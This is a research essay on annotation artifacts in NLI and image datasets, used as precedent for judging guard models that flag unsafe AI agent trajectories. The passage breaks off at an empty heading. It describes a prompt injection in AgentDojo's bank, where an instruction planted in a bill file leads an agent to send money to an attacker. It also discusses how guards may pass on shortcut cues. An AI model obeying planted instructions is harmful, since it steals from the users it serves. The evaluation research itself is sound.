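# Annotation artifacts and domain-generalization failures as precedents for agent safety evaluation

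## What a benchmark score is meant to show, and how agent safety data is made

A machine learning benchmark is a collection of examples with agreed answers. Researchers use it to compare models by counting how often each one answers correctly. This score is informative only to the extent that the examples measure the property they are meant to test, which researchers call the construct, such as whether one sentence follows from another or whether a photograph shows a cow. An annotation artifact is a pattern left in the data by how the examples were written or labelled, which a model can use to guess the answer without assessing the construct.

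During the 2010s, researchers found such traces in widely used datasets, including the wording habits of crowd workers who wrote sentences for language inference tests. They also found that models often lost accuracy in a new domain, such as another hospital or a camera at another site, because some of what the models had learned was true only in the old one. Research on this problem is called domain generalization.

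Both problems may return in newer tests of AI agent safety. Language models now write much of the data for these tests. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety filter for agents, cites four recent projects that used language models to produce agent safety training data. A model that writes unsafe examples on request may produce patterns as regular as a crowd worker's.

### Agents and the guards that watch them

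An agent is a language model that acts through tools. It receives a request, picks a function (such as one that reads a mailbox or sends a bank transfer), fills in the arguments, and reads the output before choosing the next step. Each use of a function is a tool call, and the record of requests, calls and outputs is a trajectory.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a simulated bank in which one task asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. One of the attacker's goals for the same bank is to have as much money as possible sent to the attacker's account. If an attacker writes that instruction into the file, the agent may carry it out, because it has no formal means of separating instructions from data. This attack is called a prompt injection. The legitimate payment and the theft can use the same tool and can be distinguished only by their context.

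A guard is a separate model that reads a prompt, a proposed action or a whole trajectory and labels it safe or unsafe, so that a developer can block what it flags. Tests of agents and tests of guards measure different things. A test of conduct runs the agent and records what it does, such as whether money reaches an attacker. A test of judgment gives a guard a written record and compares its verdict with a label. No agent acts during this second test, so a guard's score doesn't estimate how often an agent misbehaves. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and presents its 1,000 trajectories only as a test of guards and other evaluators.

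Three older benchmarks supply much of the material for this research. The first version of AgentDojo has four simulated environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Debenedetti and colleagues paired 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals in these environments to get 629 security cases. Ordinary code checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved by inspecting the state of the environment. A language model is not used for this check because the injected text might hijack it too.

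AgentHarm, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, tests whether an agent carries out malicious requests from its user. The ToolSafe project later split trajectories from AgentHarm and AgentDojo into single steps with risk scores, turning two tests of agent behavior into data for testing guards. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) count 731 steps from AgentHarm and 1,220 from AgentDojo in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*.

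R-Judge, by Yuan and colleagues, contains 564 agent records for a guard to label, with an average length of 5.25 turns. Accounts of the records' origin conflict. Li and colleagues call them real interaction records, while Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DRAFT*, describe them as text that a language model synthesized and people then labelled. The difference matters to anyone who uses R-Judge as a stand-in for real agent behaviour.

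### What a random split can establish

Developers divide a dataset into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they keep back for scoring. The usual division is random: shuffle the examples and put a fifth of them aside. What the test then estimates has a standard definition, which Wang and colleagues write down for trajectory safety. For a classifier f and a loss ℓ that penalizes wrong answers, the risk is

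R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from a distribution D.

D stands for the process that produced the examples: the available tools, the people or models that wrote the text, and the labelling rules. A random split draws both the training and test sets from D, so the average loss on the test set is a fair estimate of R(f). The estimate can be precise, but only for performance on D. With 1,000 independent test examples and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about one percentage point.

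Demirkiran and Ernstberger write an example as x = (s, z). The context needed to judge the action is s, which includes the user's request, the history, and the tool's description and arguments. A candidate cue, such as the length of the trajectory, is z. The label y is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and the guard's decision g(x) is 1 for block. This notation allows z to be relevant to safety. For example, a tag that marks a passage as coming from outside is a possible cue, and it also carries real information about risk.

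Suppose z is a stock phrase that agrees with the label 95% of the time in D, because the model that wrote the data tended to put it into unsafe examples. A classifier that reads z and ignores s will score about 95% on both the training set and the test set, because the shuffle put the phrase in both sets in the same proportions. A test set ten times larger would only give a more precise estimate of the same figure. If the classifier is then used at a company where the phrase agrees with the label half of the time, its accuracy will fall to 50%, and no one could have predicted that drop from the test score.

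The score on a random split thus supports a claim about data produced in the same way. To conclude that "this guard recognizes unsafe actions", we must also assume either that no rule based on z would have done as well or that the process that produced D resembles the setting where the guard will work. Both assumptions are claims about how people or models made the data.

### One pipeline, step by step

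Unsafe trajectories are rare, seldom public and expensive to label, since an expert has to find the harmful step in a long record. *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) introduces AuraGen, a pipeline that generates them synthetically, and uses it to make about 20,000 training examples. The paper uses "trajectory" to mean a plan, the list of actions an agent intends to take, before any of them has run. The steps below matter because a label chosen before the text is written can shape the wording and so leave cues to the label.

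1. Scenario and tools. Each example starts from a profile M = (E, U, C): a description of the environment, the tools in it, and constraints on the text. The scenarios come from OpenAI's GPT Store, whose tools the researchers reconstructed by hand, and from websites that list tool servers for language models. No label exists yet, and the safe and the risky plan share one profile.

2. Safe plan. A language model reads M and writes a user's request q and a plan that fulfils it harmlessly. The label is fixed before the writing, because the instruction is to produce a benign plan. A cue can enter here.

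3. Risk category. The pipeline draws a category r from a list of eight, such as privacy violations or financial loss, and one of four injection strategies. The label "unsafe" is now settled, together with the kind of harm, and the risky plan does not yet contain a word.

4. Injected risk and finished trajectory. A model receives M, q, the safe plan, the category and the strategy, and rewrites the plan. It may swap one action for a harmful one, replace a run of consecutive actions, cut the plan off and write a harmful ending, or change the middle while keeping the original last action. The label is fixed before the writing, and this is the most exposed point of the pipeline.

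5. Filter. A scoring model reads the risky plan together with its risk label and grades it from 1 to 5 on five criteria, among them whether the actions follow from one another and whether the assigned label is the best match of the eight. A rule or a small classifier turns the grades into a decision to keep or discard. No model writes plan text here, but the selection depends on the label.

Step 4 could introduce two kinds of cue. The injecting model may use the same tools and verbs whenever it receives the same category. The safe plan is also written in one pass and the risky plan in two, so a change in style partway through would predict the label. The filter could strengthen the first kind of cue, because it gives lower grades to plans whose harm fits several categories and keeps those that show their category most plainly. These are inferences from the design, and Huang and colleagues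 do not report how well one could guess the label from such features alone.

They saw the danger and took precautions with their test set, Pre-Exec Bench. From a pool of eight models, they separately drew one to write the safe plan and one to inject the risk. They also paraphrased the prompts and kept a pair of plans only if all three reviewers approved it. Reviewers then removed near-duplicates. Drawing the two models separately stops any one model's habits from dominating, but when the two models differ, the risky plan mixes their styles and the safe plan does not. A reader who checks a plan for plausibility would probably miss a pattern that shows only in the average over several hundred plans.

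Other pipelines also choose the label before generating the trajectory. *AgentDoG* (2026) samples a risk source, a failure mode and a consequence before its models construct the task, and *JANUS* (2026) keeps only simulated trajectories that match its target risk pattern. In the ATBench engine, a planner writes a blueprint with the task, the tools, the point where the risk appears and the intended safety outcome. Several simulators then write the request, tool calls, tool outputs and agent replies.

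Li and colleagues build ATBench's safe and unsafe versions from the same skeleton, so topic and choice of tools should reveal little about the label. The agent's replies still differ, and a stock refusal phrase in the safe version would be a cue. Five reviewers also audited all 1,000 trajectories and changed only five of the safe/unsafe labels. This is good evidence that the labels are right but no evidence about cues, since a correctly labeled example can still contain one. Li and colleagues raise the concern about artifacts themselves and respond by testing transfer to R-Judge, which makes the uncertain origin of R-Judge's records important.

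### Reading the scores

Most papers on guards report one or more of three measures. Take a guard that has judged 100 trajectories, 40 of them unsafe.

| | Verdict "unsafe" | Verdict "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe trajectories (40) | 36 | 4 |
| Safe trajectories (60) | 12 | 48 |

Recall is the share of unsafe trajectories that the guard catches, 36/40 = 0.90. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, 36/48 = 0.75. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.82. F1 doesn't count the 48 safe trajectories that the guard let through, so adding another hundred safe trajectories, all judged correctly, would leave it at 0.82.

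Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Here those are 0.90 and 48/60 = 0.80, so the balanced accuracy is 0.85. The extra hundred would raise it to 0.91. A guard that always returned the same verdict would get 0.5, whatever the mix of classes.

For a guard that scores each trajectory, AUC is the probability that a random unsafe trajectory scores above a random safe one, with ties counting half. The table gives 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of one unsafe and one safe trajectory. If the guard's only scores are its yes-or-no verdicts, it ranks 1,728 pairs correctly and ties on 624, so AUC is (1,728 + 312) / 2,400 = 0.85. For a yes-or-no guard, AUC always equals balanced accuracy. With finer scores, it measures the ranking over all possible thresholds, including ones nobody would use in practice.

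A measure's name can be misleading. Huang and colleagues report a "harmful detection precision" that is, by their own formula, recall. GPT-5 scores 0.990 on it but has an overall accuracy of 0.425. Since Pre-Exec Bench has 671 risky and 1,001 harmless plans, these figures imply that GPT-5 judged only about 5% of the harmless plans to be harmless, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.52.

Safiron, the guard that Huang and colleagues trained on AuraGen's data, reaches an accuracy of 0.949 on the same benchmark, while DeepSeek-V3, the best general-purpose model they tested, reaches 0.652. Some of that gap may arise because Safiron's training data was made in much the same way as the benchmark. Both come from writing a safe plan and injecting a risk by one of four strategies, and Mixtral-8×22B, which was used to generate the training data, was also one of the eight models used to generate the benchmark.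 The classifier that did best at filtering the training data had also learned from the benchmark reviewers' keep-or-discard decisions, although the paper describes the benchmark as strictly held out.

Some evidence points the other way. The benchmark's scenarios build on a different dataset. In a further trial on two systems of cooperating agents, the full guardrail also stayed above 90% accuracy when two human experts had written the risks into the plans. But that trial used only 100 plans per system. AuraGen had also generated the safe plans, so a guardrail that could tell edited plans from untouched ones would have done well too.

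The accuracy figures alone don't show how much of Safiron's lead comes from recognizing risk. Researchers who had the same problem with sentences and photographs developed ways to find cues, check whether a model uses them, and test the model on domains it has never seen. It is not yet known which of their findings hold for data like this, written by a language model that already has the label, and most of the evidence so far concerns guards.

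## Hypothesis-only baselines: predicting the label from half the input

In natural language inference, a model receives a premise, which it treats as true, and judges whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it. The correct label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes the hypothesis false, and "neutral" if it does neither. Because the label describes how the two sentences relate, the hypothesis alone should reveal little about it. A hypothesis-only baseline tests this by training a classifier on the hypotheses and labels, without the premises, and measuring how often it predicts the correct label.

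If the hypotheses contained no cues to the label, a hypothesis-only classifier could do no better than the majority baseline, which always predicts the most common label. In 2018, several groups found that such classifiers did much better than this baseline on the most popular datasets.

### How the order shaped the wording

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues published in 2015, contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. Its premises are captions of Flickr photographs. Crowd workers saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three new captions, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Each worker therefore knew the label before writing the caption, just as the AuraGen pipeline gives its language model the label before the model generates text.

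The instructions gave the example caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The true alternative replaced the dogs with "animals" and the field with "outdoors", the possible one had puppies running "to catch a stick", and the false one put the pets on a couch. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found the same patterns across the corpus. In one of its examples, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis has "at least three people" on the dock, the neutral one has the woman selling sticks "to help provide for her family", and the contradictory one has her "not taking money for any of her sticks".

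Each of these is an easy way to write the requested kind of sentence. A sentence with less detail than the caption is almost sure to be true, so entailments contain generic nouns such as "animal" and "instrument". A caption can rarely confirm or rule out a motive, so neutral hypotheses contain purpose clauses, the word "because", and modifiers such as "tall" and "sad". To write a contradiction, a worker can negate the caption, which accounts for "nobody", "no" and "nothing". Workers can also say that someone is sleeping, since that contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" also indicates a contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

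All three bamboo-stick sentences are labeled correctly. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, the problem is in the distribution of the examples, so finding it requires counting words across thousands of them.

### Scoring a word, and the length cue

To find such words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) × p(class) ) ]

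The numerator is the probability that a word and a label occur together. The denominator is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. Dividing both by p(word) gives an equivalent form that is easier to read, log [ p(class | word) / p(class) ]. This form compares the label's frequency among hypotheses containing the word with its frequency among all hypotheses. A PMI of zero means the word carries no information about the label.

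*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) analyzes a portion of SNLI in which the word "sleeping" occurs 1,747 times. Contradictions account for 84% of those uses but only about a third of all hypotheses. The ratio of these shares is 0.84 / 0.333 = 2.52, and its natural logarithm is 0.92.

PMI can overrate rare words. A word that occurs only twice, both times in contradictions, has a PMI of log 3 = 1.10 and would rank above "sleeping" by luck alone. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count, which lowers "sleeping" only to about 0.83 but lowers the word with two uses to about 0.01.

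A word with a high PMI may help predict the label in only a few examples. Even the most predictive words in SNLI are not very frequent, which Gururangan and colleagues take as a sign that workers used many different strategies. Deleting a short list of words would therefore leave most of the artifacts in place.

Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words or punctuation marks), whereas 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and a similar share of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. Workers may have produced many entailments by deleting words from the premise. Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise for 8.8% of entailments, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A hypothesis-only baseline can't use this overlap, because it never sees the premise.

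### What a classifier scores without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for the majority baseline. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results.

They repeated the test on MultiNLI, a later dataset built with the same procedure from more varied text, including fiction, letters and telephone conversations. FastText scored 53.9% on test examples from the same genres as its training data and 52.3% on examples from other genres. Always guessing the most common label scores about 35% on both. So the cues are weaker in MultiNLI, but a change of genre removes hardly any of them. They come from the instructions given to the workers, which were the same in every genre. Testing on a held-out domain exposes only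 cues that differ between domains.

The 67% figure overstates how many labels the cues reveal, because random guessing among three labels is right a third of the time. If the cues reveal the label for a share k of the examples and the classifier guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/3. An accuracy of 67% therefore implies that k is about 0.5. For MultiNLI, k is about 0.31.

To measure how much models that see both sentences rely on the same cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test examples into "easy" ones, which fastText had labeled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. They then scored three strong models of the time on both sets. The best, the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI it scored 77.0% overall and 64.1% on the hard examples. They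 concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

The large drop doesn't by itself prove that DIIN relies on the cues. A model that had learned only fastText's rule would score zero on the hard examples by construction, so DIIN must be using the premise for many of them. The hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons, since they include unusual cases, such as an entailment with "nobody" in it, and probably more than their share of mislabeled ones. It is safer to conclude that 86.5% averages two very different levels of performance, and that the lower one is a better guide to how the model will perform where the cues are missing. Training on the hard examples alone to fix this can create new cues (a later section covers such filtering).

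### Ten datasets, built in three ways

SNLI and MultiNLI were built the same way. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a small neural network on ten datasets, which they grouped by how the sentence pairs were obtained. For "elicited" datasets, people wrote a hypothesis to fit a given label. For "judged" datasets, a program paired the sentences and people then labeled the pairs. "Recast" datasets were converted automatically from data for other language tasks.

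| Construction | Dataset | Pairs (approx.) | Majority baseline (%) | Hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited | SNLI | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| Elicited | MultiNLI (same genres) | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| Judged | JOCI | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| Judged | SciTail | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| Judged | SICK | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| Judged | MPE | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Judged | ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
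| Recast | SPR | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| Recast | FN+ | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Recast | DPR | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. Its gains were large on the elicited datasets, as expected if writing hypotheses to order creates cues. But its gain on SPR, whose hypotheses nobody wrote to order, was about as large as its gain on MultiNLI, and Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend related to how the datasets were constructed.

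Dataset size, and not only construction, may explain the results in the table. The baseline failed only on the four smallest datasets, which have at most about 10,000 pairs each. A neural network may not find a cue in so few examples, so these failures are only weak evidence that the data is free of such cues. The same caution applies to the agent safety datasets R-Judge and ATBench, which are smaller still.

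The cues available to the hypothesis-only model differed between datasets. In SNLI they were individual words, and three of the ten most frequent give-away words for contradiction refer to sleep. In FN+, whose makers replaced single words with supposed paraphrases, bad replacements often made the sentence ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations." Poliak and colleagues checked a sample of 200 by hand. Among the hypotheses that the model had labeled correctly, 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of the non-entailed ones. The model could therefore do fairly well by detecting bad grammar.

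SPR is harder to judge. Many of its hypotheses state that a participant in an event had a certain property. Under almost any premise, "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on SPR, above the best published result for any model (80.6%). Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias, because the model is using a regularity of the real world rather than a habit of the annotators. The two kinds of bias can't be distinguished by the score alone, so someone has to examine what the classifier learned.

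### Models that learn the annotator

If cues come from writers' habits, the number of writers matters. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three crowdsourced datasets that recorded who wrote each example. OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, had 84 writers for 5,457 examples, and one writer wrote 24% of them. CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice set, had 132 writers for about 11,000 examples, and MultiNLI had 380 for about 400,000.

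Geva and colleagues first gave the classifier the writer's identity as an extra input. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. A 1.7-point gain on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant. They then trained a classifier to identify the writer from the text alone. Its F1 scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, but below 0.5 for the most productive MultiNLI writers. A model can therefore identify who wrote many of the examples without being given names.

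For the last experiment, they split the data so that no writer appeared in both the training and test sets, which made each writer or small group of writers a held-out domain. On OpenBookQA, they held out five groups of five minor writers, and accuracy fell each time compared with a random split of the same size, by 12 to 23 points on average. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in about half the cases and rose in the rest.

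Accuracy could also fall because the held-out writers wrote harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues held out each of the most productive writers in turn and moved between 10% and 30% of that person's examples into the training set. If the questions were inherently hard, training on a few of them should make little difference. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had lacked exposure to the writer's language. It barely changed on MultiNLI, which suggests that differences in accuracy there reflect difficulty. MultiNLI is far larger and less dominated by a few writers, and both differences may have made exposure to a particular writer's language matter less.

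Geva and colleagues recommend that training and test sets have different annotators. This isn't possible when a single language model wrote the whole dataset. Pre-Exec Bench used a pool of eight models, so its data could in principle be split by model. Whether that would help depends on how differently language models write.

### Language models as the crowd

Proebsting and Poliak tested this directly by giving the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote a true, a possible and a false alternative for about 44,500 SNLI captions. The prompt included the crowd workers' worked example about the two dogs. Proebsting and Poliak also tried PaLM 2 but dropped it because they agreed with only 77% of its labels in a sample of 300 pairs.

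They then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It scored 72% on the human-written sentences, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's. GPT-4's labels were the easiest to predict and also the most reliable, with the two researchers confirming 94% of those they sampled. The classifier is predicting the label specified in the prompt, which it can do whether or not the resulting sentence fits that label. In the same sample, the researchers disputed 16% of GPT-4's entailments.

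The language models' cues are much cruder than the human ones. The models relied heavily on a few cues, while people used many different ones, each less often. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of all those it wrote, and Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. A longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), gave a simple word-counting classifier only the ten most informative words for each dataset. The classifier exceeded 60% accuracy on every dataset written by a language model but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

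Some of the give-away words came from the prompt. Its example of a true caption begins "There are animals outdoors", and 99% of Mistral's 16,707 uses of "There" are in entailments. "Outdoors" is a give-away for entailment in the text of all three models. "Catch", from the example about puppies and a stick, is a give-away for neutral sentences in Llama's text, and "sitting" and "couch" are give-aways for contradictions in Mistral's. Language models tend to copy features of their context, so the examples in a generator's prompt are a likely source of cues.

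### Which cues the generators share

Proebsting and Poliak also trained a classifier on each writer's hypotheses and tested it on all the others. The table gives the accuracy of the BERT classifiers.

| Tested on | Trained on SNLI | Trained on Llama | Trained on Mistral | Trained on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Llama | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
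| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

Each row's value is highest when the training and test text have the same writer, so every writer has cues of its own. But the classifiers also do far better than chance on text from generators they have never seen. In the GPT-4 row, the classifier trained on GPT-4's own text beats the one-in-three chance level by 0.63, and the one trained on Llama's text beats it by 0.48, or 76% as much. This share runs from 62% to 76% across the six pairs of different language models, so roughly two thirds of the gain from these cues remains when the generator changes.

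Some words on the give-away lists are shared between models. "Outdoors" marks entailment in all three sets, and "sleeping" and "cat" mark contradiction for both Llama and GPT-4. Other cues are specific to one model. Llama's contradictions often involve a celebrity or autographs, Mistral's a bench, and GPT-4's a pool. Mixing several generators in one dataset would dilute the model-specific cues but barely affect the shared ones.

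The classifier trained on human text was more accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses (0.88) than on new human ones (0.72). A classifier trained on GPT-4's hypotheses reached only 0.65 on SNLI. A likely explanation is that GPT-4's hypotheses contain a subset of the artifacts found in human ones, and contain them more consistently, so training on human text transfers well to GPT-4's text but not the reverse.

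This evidence has limits. All three generators received the same prompt with one example, so the experiment can't separate cues common to language models from cues caused by that prompt. Proebsting and Poliak also studied raw output, whereas pipelines such as AuraGen vary their prompts and filter the results, which may leave fewer cues. Finally, all three generators date from 2023, and the 2025 version of the study analyzes text from the same models, so it isn't a replication. A newer model might vary its wording more or respond to the prompt even more uniformly, and these results don't show which.

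### What a low score leaves open

Hypothesis-only baselines soon became a routine check on new datasets, and researchers began to treat a score near chance as a sign of quality. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built two datasets to show why they should not. For one, they made three copies of every SNLI example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. Because each hypothesis now appears once with every label, a hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance, even though a classifier given both parts can get the label directly from the premise.

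A premise-only baseline would catch that trick, so the other dataset hides the label in the combination. Feng and colleagues put one code word in the premise (A, C or E) and one in the hypothesis (B, D or F):

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

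Each row and each column of the table contains every label once, so neither code word alone predicts the label, but the two together determine it. Both partial-input baselines therefore gain nothing from the code words, while a model given both sentences can use the code words to get a perfect score without understanding either one.

Feng and colleagues then looked for such combinations in the real SNLI. Their hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1%. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples that had counted as hard. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". People in photographs tend to smile at cameras, so the right answer is contradiction. They regard the extra word as useless to a human reader and hence as an artifact. This may overstate the case slightly, since some last nouns must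 carry real information about whether a hypothesis is true. Still, the result confirms that SNLI has cues that the standard check misses. Word overlap between premises and entailments is another such cue.

### What a high score leaves open

A high hypothesis-only score does not prove that models trained on the full data ignore the premise. The hypothesis-only classifier was given no premise, and a model that has one may use it. Similarly, a student who could guess the answer from the options may still read the question.

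Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether RoBERTa, a language model of the BERT family, relies only on the hypothesis. They started from examples that a partial-input or word-counting model had labeled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain a cue. They then rewrote each premise by hand to change the correct label, without changing the hypothesis. One hypothesis describes a girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise sets the scene in a green field (contradiction), and the edited premise sets it in the Sahara (entailment). A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep giving the old answer and get nearly all of these examples wrong.

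RoBERTa's accuracy averaged 73% on the 300 edited SNLI examples, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning sign that a full model could ignore the context, but does not show that the model actually ignores it.

Their title slightly overstates their results. Although they report accuracy consistently above 70%, it fell to 42% where the edit had turned a neutral example into an entailment. Neutral hypotheses are the ones with added motives and details, and such wording may have led RoBERTa to predict "neutral" even after the new premise had made the hypothesis true. The overall loss of 18 points is also consistent with some reliance on cues. A later paper with more tasks and datasets, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models trained on full inputs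 may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data. To learn whether a particular model does, researchers have to test it, for example with paired edits or with HANS, a test set described in a later section.

### Answering without the question

In all these experiments, researchers trained a classifier on the partial input. Large language models can attempt the task without this training, which changes what the score means. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models the answer options from multiple-choice tests without the questions. Each prompt included 5 to 25 solved examples. On three common benchmarks, the models beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 33 percentage points.

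Memorized test questions could explain such a result, so Balepur and colleagues also showed the models each question with four identical options or four blank ones. Only a model that had memorized the answer's letter could succeed, and the models rarely beat the baseline. The highest choices-only score, 58.5%, came from HellaSwag, a benchmark where models choose the right continuation of a text. People wrote the correct continuations and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may reveal the answer. Balepur and colleagues therefore advise benchmark makers to produce all options the same way. AuraGen instead writes safe plans in one pass and risky plans in two.

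A model can also succeed without relying on style, by inferring the question from the options and answering it. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) looked for this in 12 more recent models. All scored well above chance when given only the options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

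The written reasoning contained some shallow tricks. For a question about exothermic reactions, one model picked "car engine" because the other three options were things found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the answer. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time if it chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. This reasoning passed three standard checks of faithfulness, and Balepur and colleagues call it soft evidence.

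Researchers disagree about what to do with such scores. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) treats them as a basic defect of the format. It proposes that models answer without seeing any options and that another language model compare their answers with the reference answer, a change that altered the ranking of several models. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, keep the format and try to distinguish flawed questions from those that models can infer from the options. Three strong models see only the options, choose an answer and guess the question. BenchMarker reports a shortcut only if their majority answer is right and the guessed question differs from the real one. With GPT-5 as the judge, its verdicts agreed with human labels in 82% of cases, while a judge that never reported a flaw would have agreed in 64%.

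Balepur and colleagues also audited MMLU-Pro, an earlier repair that used a language model to write additional wrong options and make an older benchmark harder. Accuracy fell, but some of the new options were implausible and some questions ended up with more than one correct answer, which shows that a drop in accuracy after a repair can mean the questions got worse.

The strength of the classifier therefore affects how to interpret a partial-input score. FastText can't reconstruct a missing premise, so it mostly picks up surface wording, whereas GPT-5 can often infer what is missing, so its score reflects both surface cues and inference. If a researcher deleted the user's request from an agent's record and a strong language model still recognized the unsafe cases, it might have spotted the generator's stock phrases or inferred the request from the tool calls. Running a weak classifier on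 the same records would help distinguish between these explanations.

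## Image datasets whose background and source give away the label

The cues in SNLI came from sentences that people wrote, but in image datasets they can also come from how the pictures were collected. Pictures come from particular places, cameras or institutions, and some of these sources supply more examples of one class than another. The source then predicts the label, so anything in the picture that identifies the source becomes a cue.

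Most photographs of cows show them on grass. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, submitted pictures of cows to a commercial recognition service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service's top labels included "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal. A few photographs can't show how common this failure is, so they also built a dataset to measure it.

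### Animals at unseen camera sites

Biologists use camera traps, which take pictures automatically when they detect heat or motion, so no photographer chooses the shot. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 such sites in the American Southwest, sorted into 15 animal classes and an "empty" class. They kept to one region so that the same species would appear across sites. But each site has its own mix of species, so a classifier could learn to associate a particular rock with coyotes.

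They trained a standard image network on ten sites and held out nine others for testing. At the ten training sites, images from even days of the month were used for training and images from odd days for testing. The table gives the share of non-empty images that the network misclassified.

| Input | Error at familiar sites (%) | Error at new sites (%) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 19.06 | 41.04 | 115% |
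| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14 | 19.56 | 140% |
| Cropped, counting a burst of frames as correct if any frame is | 5.52 | 12.06 | 118% |

The overall mix of species is similar at the familiar and new sites, so it probably doesn't explain the increase. The error rate still more than doubles at new sites after cropping removes most of the background, which is the obvious possible cause. However, a crop keeps some background, and lighting, camera type and viewing angle also vary between sites. The experiment therefore shows that the network learned something specific to its training sites, but doesn't identify what it learned. *WildIng* (2026) combines these images with pictures from the Serengeti to test recognition across regions.

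A simulated tool environment, such as AgentDojo's bank, resembles a camera site in that every trajectory recorded there has the same tools and much of the same text in the background.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's name

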